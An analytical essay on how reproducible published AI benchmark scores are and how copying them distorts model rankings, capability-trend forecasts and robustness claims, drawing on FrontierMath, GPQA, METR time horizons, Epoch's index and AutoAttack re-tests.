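In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2 percent. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, published its own result on 18 April 2025, two days after o3's public release, and the score was closer to 10 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

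Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible explanations for the gap, and more than one may be right: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, given the model more computing time per problem, or tested it on a different selection of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. If the 180 were among the 290, the selection alone could not explain the gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems, and even if all 29 came from the older 180, the score on those 180 would be only 16 percent.

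Computing time was part of the reason OpenAI's score for o3 differed from Epoch AI's. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had attributed the 25 percent to "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI noted that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each had two scores, one of at most 10 percent and the other of at least 25 percent.

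The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, found that the public o3 did significantly worse on it than the December preview. The 25 percent may therefore be a correct measurement of a system that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

If o3's rivals still scored 2 percent under Epoch AI's setup, o3 would lead them, as the announcement claimed, but by a factor of about five rather than more than 12.

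FrontierMath scores have remained hard to reuse reliably for other reasons. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold but re-ran only some recent, strong models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Technical failures also affected individual scores. When xAI's Grok 4 scored 2 percent on the hardest tier in 2025, eight of its 48 attempts had network errors or timeouts, which generally counted as wrong answers. It solved one problem, so the failures probably had little effect on its score, but a reader who copied the 2 percent would not have known about them.

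### Close agreement on GPQA

In another comparison, by contrast, outsiders got nearly the same scores as developers. Epoch AI chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own. Its data cover models released from 2023 to 2025, and seven of the eight chosen were released in 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
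|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

The published scores and Epoch AI's scores differ by at most 2.8 points and rank the models in the same order. Comparing one model's published score with another model's score from Epoch AI gives the wrong order in only one of the 56 possible pairings, where GPT-5's published 85.7 is higher than the 84.8 that Epoch AI measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

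Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores, but its test could miss small exaggerations. The standard error of its own scores was 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer's figure had to be roughly 4 to 6 points off to count as significantly different. Seven of the published figures come from the developers (Mistral's comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed), and six of those seven are higher than Epoch AI's. The average excess is 1.1 points. Developers' figures may therefore be slightly high, but by too little to matter unless the models' scores are very close.

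The choice of models matters too. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 percent on the same test, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones. A comparison that included every model from each developer might contain more cases like this.

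Differences between the benchmarks may explain why scores agree well on GPQA but differ widely elsewhere. GPQA Diamond has short questions, fixed answer options and no tools, and recent reasoning models are less sensitive to prompts than the models of 2023 were. On FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator has to choose a scaffold, a token budget and many other settings. Results on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, are consistent with this explanation. Reuel and colleagues flagged divergent scores from different organizations for only six of its 401 models, though most of the 401 had scores from only one organization.

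Scores also agree partly because evaluators check their results against the published ones. Epoch AI's newsletter post says that people who test open models through outside providers have to experiment a lot to reproduce known scores. An evaluator who gets 60 percent where the developer reported 70 will look for a bug, while one who gets 70 will usually stop. This is sensible, but it means the second score is not fully independent of the first.

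### Rankings in cybersecurity tests

Epoch AI's comparison covers one well-worn benchmark. Specialist benchmarks, with fewer users to find the faults, look much worse. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight sets of cybersecurity questions, 48,662 questions in all, and then changed one rule at a time where they could. Some released rules wrecked a model's score:

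| Model and benchmark | Rule | Score | Alternative rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench | Stop at the first line break | 0.0 | Let the model finish | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | At most 5 tokens | 0.3 | At most 16 tokens | 81.4 |
| Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | Reply must match exactly | 0.3 | Reply must begin with the answer | 80.0 |
| Gemma-4 on a CTI-Bench task | Count only readable answers | 100.0 | Count all answers | 0.2 |

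Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the first line break came during the reasoning. GPT-5.4 never answered, because Microsoft's service rejects requests for fewer than 16 tokens. Its 0.3 percent score came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct answers. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were right.

Plausible scores are more dangerous to copy than scores like 0.3 or 100 percent, which should make anyone suspect a fault. Berriche and colleagues scored RedSage-Bench in two standard ways, by extracting the answer from the model's text and by comparing the probabilities of the options. Gemma-4 got 45.7 percent with the first method and 86.6 with the second, while Qwen3.6 got 85.9 and 59.2, so each model beat the other by more than 27 points under one of the methods. Most models' scores changed much less between methods, with a median change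 of 2.8 points among those affected.

Berriche and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether a model can rate the severity of a software flaw and name the group behind an attack. Tau between the two benchmarks was 0.29 for rating flaws and 0.24 for naming attackers. Without ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the benchmarks order about 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Some disagreement is natural because the questions are different, but Berriche and colleagues attribute most of it to the scoring. For example, one benchmark gives partial credit where the other marks an answer right or wrong, and the two treat alternative names for the same hacking group differently.

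They then built a harness that applied the same rules wherever the benchmarks allowed, and retested all ten models. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the 100 computer security questions taken from MMLU, all four models specialized for cybersecurity fell three to seven places. A buyer who chose one of them from the original ranking may have been misled by how the benchmark was scored.

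The common harness isn't neutral, since it relies on a language model to judge answers and the researchers acknowledge that some of its rules are open to dispute. One broken model can also change the ranks of several others, since Gemma-4's rise of seven places on SecEval must push other models down. But the researchers couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they checked across the eight benchmarks from documentation alone, so an author who copies these scores usually can't find out which rules produced them.

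### Rewording the questions

A harness fixes one wording for each question, and the choice of wording is partly arbitrary. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword 500 problems each from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. A second model removed any version whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered every version.

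On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4 percent with the original wording. It solved 99.2 percent of the problems in at least one version and 38.2 percent in every version. The gap between these last two figures averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

That figure is easy to misread because the worst-case score falls as researchers add versions. A model that answered each version correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, would get all 21 versions right on only 34 percent of problems. The worst-case score is therefore a poor guide to the score under any single alternative wording. The effect also depended on the type of change. Adding blank space turned 11.7 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9 percent. No human checked the reworded problems or the grading, so some of the newly wrong answers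 may be responses to questions that had become unclear.

Rankings changed much less than scores. Ranking models by worst-case score instead of reported score reversed the order of six of the 84 pairs (7 percent) across the three benchmarks. In all six, the reported scores were less than 10 points apart. The hardest types of rewording were mostly the same across models, so much of the effect cancels when models are compared, but only if all of them are tested on the same versions.

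### Astra and its rivals in September 2026

Companies still change these figures as they publish them. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a table that included Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and its own older GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. These are the scores for the hardest tier of FrontierMath:

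| Model | First version | Three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |

Fable led Sol by almost 5 points, then trailed by 2.5, then tied. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, the size of the tier's private set, so Fable's score fell from 36 problems to 32, then rose to 34. Astra stayed first throughout. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run. Forlini notes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may have switched between sources.

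Two Anthropic models gained on a health benchmark, so not every revision favored OpenAI. The table also reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, so each figure partly reflects luck, much as the best of several runs would.

Independent tests ranked the same models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores Astra and Sol at 61 each on its general index, 5 points behind Fable 5.1. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra is narrowly ahead of both Sol and Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. These indices combine different benchmarks, so they can disagree even if every underlying score is right.

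The ranking of coding agents reverses more sharply. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in the same week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that the companies' published figures would put Muse Spark first, ahead of GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, Fable 5.1 leads with 70, while Astra and Muse Spark both score about 67. Each model on the index ran in its own company's scaffold, so the index compares products, not models alone.

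The largest gap for Astra came from a single organization that tested it in two ways. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores:

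| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9. That is a real result, and Astra's 62.7 was also the best score any model had reached under the standard setup. But comparing the 99.9 with a rival's standard score would inflate Astra's lead by more than 35 points. ARC Prize will now label and list both kinds of score on its leaderboard, so an author who copies from it can at least take every model's score from the same column.

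## Forecasts drawn from published scores

Forecasters of AI progress collect published scores, plot them against release dates and extend the trend line, and they rarely test the systems themselves. The scores usually come from many teams with different evaluation protocols, so changes in protocol may account for some of the apparent progress. The resulting score offsets affect a forecast differently from a ranking, because a forecast depends on the line's slope and the date when it crosses some level.

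### Sample efficiency read off published curves

Florian Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* estimated how quickly agents were learning to do more with less practice. It dates from 2021 and newer agents have replaced the ones it covers, but it describes its handling of copied data in unusual detail. Dorner defined the sample efficiency of an agent as 1/S, where S is the number of steps of practice (samples) it needs to reach a given score. He preferred this to comparing scores because twice the score may not mean twice the skill, whereas needing half the samples plainly means twice the efficiency. The method had five steps:

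1. Find the papers with results on a benchmark. Dorner began with papers he knew and the top Google Scholar results, then added every comparable result that those papers quoted until no new ones turned up.
2. Fix a level of performance, such as DQN's median score on 57 Atari games or a return of 2,000 on HalfCheetah.
3. Read off each published training curve the number of samples at which it first reaches that level.
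4. At the date of each paper, note the smallest number that any agent had needed so far.
5. Fit an exponential curve to these records.

On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the level of performance. On simulated robots it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when it saw only pixels. Dorner did not re-run any of the agents, because earlier studies had shown that results in this field are hard to replicate.

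Most of the curves for the early Atari agents had already been copied once. Dorner took seven of the 13 curves, including those for DQN and Rainbow, from the paper that introduced Rainbow. This probably made those seven easier to compare, since one team had plotted them together. The later agents' curves came from their own papers. On the robot tasks, the line combines results from v1 of the environments until the end of 2018 with results from v2 or an unstated version after that.

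Some published curves contradicted each other. The paper introducing the PlaNet agent shows a 5th-percentile score of around 600 on a running task after about 1,000 episodes. Scores on that task cannot be negative, so the average must have been at least 0.95 × 600 = 570. But the paper on the later Dreamer agent plots an average for PlaNet that stays below 524 for five million steps. Dorner used a third PlaNet curve, from the paper on the SLAC agent. He also had to guess the units on one axis in the SUNRISE paper, where a literal reading would have made the agent better than all earlier ones by several orders of magnitude. Since the trend follows the record scores, one wrong guess of that kind could have determined it for years.

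Dorner lists several other weaknesses. A noisy curve can cross the target early by luck. The published curves rarely reached the scores in the same papers' tables, and this shortfall was second largest for DQN, the oldest agent, which may exaggerate later progress. The estimate can also depend more on the choice of fit than on the data. For the hardest Atari target, the score of the agent C51, the record changed only once in three years. The main method gives a doubling time of 18 months for this target, but three alternative fits give 1.2, 26 and 43 months.

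The most serious problem is that tuning can look like algorithmic progress. Dorner compared the best agents' scores at each amount of practice, and the two 2019 results with the least practice seemed to show a lot of progress. Both were essentially Rainbow, a 2017 agent, retuned by van Hasselt and colleagues and by Kielak. Dorner puts the gain in sample efficiency at more than tenfold. Over two years, a tenfold gain would count as a doubling every seven months, although the algorithm was essentially the same.

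These two points do not enter the 10-to-18-month estimate, which uses the full set of 57 games and longer training. The same problem could affect that estimate less visibly, because researchers paid more attention to sample efficiency over time and Dorner could not tune the older agents to match. Suppose efficiency appears to double four times in 44 months, or once every 11 months. If the first agent would have needed half as many samples with good settings, only three doublings remain and the doubling time is almost 15 months. Dorner argues that a large effect of this kind would have left the earliest agents well above the fitted line, and they were not. This is somewhat reassuring, but a steady shift in tuning effort would tilt the whole line without producing outliers.

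Growth in the amount of training can also make the trend in scores steeper. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects increased training from 200 million frames per Atari game to 90 billion. The record median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on training, but every 23 months among agents trained on 200 million frames. A forecaster who copied the record scores without checking the frame counts would have attributed a good deal of the progress from extra training to better algorithms.

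### How an error in one score enters a trend

If every score in a series is too high by the same amount, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope, so the forecaster gets the rate of progress right but predicts that a given score will be reached too early. If the error changes over time, the slope is wrong too.

The size of the error depends on the scale. Forecasters often convert percentages to log-odds, because a straight line through percentages eventually passes 100:

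log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of correct answers. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 80 percent has log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. A benchmark on which the best score rises from 50 to 80 percent in a year therefore shows growth of 1.39 a year. The table gives the growth that a forecaster would calculate from the two scores if some of them were wrong.

| Reported scores | Growth per year | Compared with the true growth |
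|---|---|---|
| 50 and 80 (both correct) | 1.39 | |
| 50 and 85 (last score too high) | 1.73 | 25% faster |
| 45 and 80 (first score too low) | 1.59 | 14% faster |
| 55 and 85 (both too high) | 1.53 | 11% faster |

With the last score at 85, the newest model also appears about three months ahead of schedule, because the extra 0.35 in log-odds is a quarter of a year's growth. The bottom row shows that the same offset in percentage points is a larger change in log-odds at higher scores. Five points add 0.20 at 50 percent, 0.35 at 80 percent and 0.75 at 90 percent. The last of these is more than six months of progress. An offset in a copied score can therefore distort a forecast more as a benchmark nears its ceiling.

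More data points help only somewhat. With ten evenly spaced scores over the year, if the first is 5 points too low, the fitted slope rises by about 7 percent, half as much as with two scores. The same log-odds error in a score near the middle of the series changes the slope by less than 1 percent. Errors in the oldest and newest scores distort the slope most, and the oldest scores are usually the hardest to check.

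Noise also raises a trend line fitted to record scores, because each record is the highest of several results. If the number of competing models stays the same, this mostly shifts the forecast dates. If the number grows, the line also gets steeper. Suppose two models compete for the record in the first year and 20 in the last, all equally good, and each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score exceeds the models' true score by 1.1 points in the first year and 3.7 in the last, so the record rises by 2.6 points without any improvement in the models.

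### An index built from 59 benchmarks

Forecasters now track mostly language models, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend over several years. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from other organizations' leaderboards and for the remaining 14 from developers' own reports. These 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, which Epoch AI included because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. By the definition of a copied number, the scores for 46 of the 59 benchmarks are copied.

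The index uses a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI model together with the difficulty of each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

probability that model i answers question j correctly = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

where σ converts log-odds back to a probability, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This structure gives some protection against offsets. If the reported log-odds of every model on one benchmark are too high by the same amount c, the fit lowers that benchmark's difficulty by c / a_j and leaves the abilities alone. The protection fails when the offset differs between models, as it did for LLaMA and Falcon on MMLU, one of the 14 tests. Such an error goes into the model's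 ability, and it counts for more when the model has few other scores. Epoch AI requires at least four.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. To counter this, it also uses its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are high or low. In Epoch AI's GPQA comparison, developers' figures were only about a point too high on average, so ordinary exaggeration is probably a small problem here. Any bias from the 14 tests should be largest for the models of 2023 and 2024, whose developers reported them most. If those scores were too high, the index overstates the early models' ability and understates later growth.

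The index also uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company. Epoch AI does this to capture the upper end of each model's ability. Recent models often have several effort levels, while most early ones had a single setting, so luck has more chances to raise a recent model's score. This upward bias grows over time, although it is probably small compared with the real gain from longer reasoning.

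Epoch AI also has to combine scores from different versions of a test. It found errors in 43 percent of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, so it treats 57 percent as the maximum when it rescales old scores. A score of 30 percent is therefore counted as about 53 percent. This would overstate the score of a model that got credit for matching a wrong answer. If a model has taken both versions, Epoch AI counts only the new score. It also refits the statistical model behind the index when new results arrive, so an AI model's index value can change even if nobody has tested it again. A forecaster who copies index values at different times may be mixing slightly different scales.

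Despite these weaknesses, the main trend does not seem to be caused by copying. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. In the April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. Three of the measures accelerated, including the mathematics index. Developers' reports cannot explain the acceleration in that index, because its data come from Epoch AI's own tests and an independent project called MathArena.

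Epoch AI also prepared each data set in four ways, one using only record scores and another only the main numbered models from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. This addresses the problem of fitting a line through record scores, and one version keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress. These comparisons cannot detect errors in the scores, because all four versions draw on the same scores. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, so acceleration may not occur on every kind of task.

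A line tracking the record score can also combine several companies' progress without showing which company made it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and took over the record, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Even if every score is accurate, a forecaster who sees two accelerations in the overall record might expect a fourfold speed-up, although each company sped up only once.

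### New software, new tasks

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 to the scaffold, environments and token limits used to run the benchmark. When Epoch AI retested key models after the upgrade, the same models scored significantly higher. Someone who kept the old scores for early models and added new scores for later ones would have counted the upgrade as AI progress. In the earlier example, if an upgrade would have raised the first model's score from 45 to 50 percent but nobody retests that model, growth looks 14 percent faster than it is.

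Epoch AI avoided this by showing only scores from the new version in its default graph. The graph covers a shorter history as a result, since it leaves out models that Epoch AI did not test again. Smaller differences remain between Epoch AI and other testers. For example, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, but it calculates that leaving out the other 16 changes GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

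Forecasts based on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, have a similar problem. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half of the time. METR tests the models itself, but others who forecast from its results are using copied numbers. METR Time Horizons is also one of the 32 leaderboards in Epoch AI's index, so agreement between the two trends is not entirely independent evidence.

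In January 2026 METR (2026) changed both the tasks and the software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models again:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
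| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises the number of doublings per year from 2.2 to 2.8, or 26 percent, though METR describes it as 20 percent faster progress. The new estimate is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

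Changing the software had a smaller effect, which varied by model. On the old tasks, the move to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Two of the five models tested on those tasks under both systems, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran under both systems got almost the same horizons. Since the confidence intervals are also very wide, much of the difference on the old tasks may be noise.

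The estimated doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because the new trend line reuses some old measurements. METR runs all of its own tests, but GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold, so it did not retest them and copied their old horizons into the start of the new line.

Later changes had the opposite effect. METR (2026) reported in March that it had made a mistake in regularization, a penalty in the fitting that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less, which flattens the line. METR notes that as models come to solve nearly all of its tasks, its results depend more on choices such as how to regularize.

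The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 131 days, that shifts the forecast date of any given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

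Even perfectly measured time horizons may not grow evenly with ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's new estimates, models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 60-minute horizon, in early 2025. Part of the speed-up in horizon growth around 2024 may come from this flat stretch in difficulty.

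Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Having people attempt such tasks is expensive. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

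### One company's loss curve

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave forecasters a series of scores measured under a single protocol. The paper reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its own models predict text before any later training. The scores are log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI that the models had not trained on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use this measure in shared safety standards.

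In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the series since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that a later update gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the method. The ratio is unstable because the early slope is so small. If the true early rate were 0.030 a year, the speed-up would be about five times.

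OpenAI measured every model on the same data, so a constant offset in the scores does not affect the slope, but nobody else can repeat the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises two doubts. The held-out data set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which the blog's author thinks is possible but unlikely. The series also may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

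The tokenizer could matter because the error is an average per token. Suppose a model's average error is 0.5 and the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. The same total error then gives an average of 0.526, and the rise of 0.026 is more than a year of progress at the early rate. Such a rise would hide real gains before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The tokenizer change could not have caused the turn in February 2026, which came long after GPT-4o.

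Forecasts can also be wrong when the measurements behind them are correct. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the steep part of the line reflects a one-time catch-up, and a forecaster should not extend it for years. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting change of pace, but the 13 points are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

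The curve also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that the loss measures. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in 2026. METR's researchers suggest one possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

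Anthropic has since released its own curve, which Kaplan (2026) printed alongside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to METR's update, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A single record line drawn through both sets of figures would show a meaningless trend, because a change of leader would also be a change of scale.

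### Which forecasts copying can change

Copying old scores hardly affects forecasts of the general direction over several years. On METR's new estimates, the horizon doubled about six and a half times, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The largest revision in January, to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, was about one and a quarter doublings. Even if all the other old horizons were wrong by that much in the same direction, progress would still clearly be rapid.

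Forecasts of when a system will reach a given level are more exposed, but the error is easy to estimate:

error in the date = offset / growth per year

with both on the scale of the fitted line. An offset of 5 points near 80 percent costs three months if log-odds grow by 1.39 a year, and six weeks if they grow twice as fast. Rapid progress therefore makes copied scores less harmful to this kind of forecast. The choice of starting year often matters more. Five further doublings would take the horizon from 320 minutes to about 171 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. At METR's old rate since 2023 that takes 27 months, at the revised rate 21, and at the revised rate since 2024 only 15. Revising the tasks and software moved the date by about six months, and so did leaving out one year of data.

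Claims that progress has sped up need better data than claims that it continues, because they compare two slopes, each fitted to a short stretch of the series. Epoch AI estimated that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, using data from before METR's revision. That revision alone changed the growth rate since 2023 by 26 percent. The two percentages measure different things, but they are close enough that one version of one test is not sufficient evidence for a 40 percent acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate of a 90 percent acceleration in its Epoch Capabilities Index is less fragile, because the index uses many benchmarks. The mathematics index also accelerated, but it adds little independent support, because most of its data come from Epoch AI tests that are also used in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

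Using copied scores can change which company a forecast predicts will lead. Rival models are often only a few points apart, and systematic errors that differ between companies do not cancel when their scores are compared. A three-month error matters little in a five-year projection, but it may be larger than the gap between the companies. Like rankings, these forecasts need scores from one tester using one protocol.

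Dorner proposed repeating his study after re-running and tuning every agent, or perhaps a small subset of them. His study suggests that a forecaster with little money should start by re-testing the oldest and newest systems, which would remove much of the risk because the ends of a series have the most influence on its slope. Commercial language models have to be re-tested early, because developers withdraw them. METR finished testing one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks shortly before their developer retired them, and had to use the old software.

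## Safety claims that rest on other people's numbers

Published scores also support safety claims, where ranking systems wrongly can lead someone to deploy the more dangerous one. How much a copied score matters depends on the claim. A company that claims its model is safer than a rival's needs a score for the rival, which often comes from somebody else's test. Researchers who claim a new defence improves on earlier ones need scores for the earlier defences, and can either copy those scores or re-run the defences. A developer who claims a model stays below a danger threshold needs only its own model's score and a fixed level to compare it with, so copying matters much less.

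### Forty-nine defences under one test

The best evidence comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing its pixels slightly. Researchers rate a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within a set limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run some attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. Weak attacks miss changes that would have worked, which makes the score too high. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and how far it exceeds the true value depends on how hard the researchers attacked their own defence.

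In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that uses the same settings for every model. They ran it on 49 models from recent papers, retraining models with the original code when they couldn't get the originals. They counted an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeded. AutoAttack gave 48 of the models lower scores than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The other model scored 0.03 points higher, and its developers had used a test that needed much more computation. In nine further tests of defences that behave partly at random, every score was lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

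The largest group was 25 models tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, with the same limit on pixel changes. These are the five with the highest published scores:

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Rank, reported | Rank, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 36.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral training, one version | 66.9 | 26.9 | 2 | 22 |
| Training with unlabeled data | 62.5 | 59.5 | 3 | 1 |
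| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.6 | 4 | 16 |
| Bilateral training, another version | 58.6 | 29.4 | 5 | 21 |

The 25 models form 300 pairs, and the re-test reversed the published order of 96 of them (32 percent). Eighty of those reversals involve at least one of five defences that had reported 57 percent or more but scored below 37 percent on the re-test. Among the other 20 models, the re-test reversed only 16 of 190 pairs (8 percent). The median drop across all 25 was 4 points, so most of the published scores were only slightly too high, but readers had no way to tell which ones were badly wrong.

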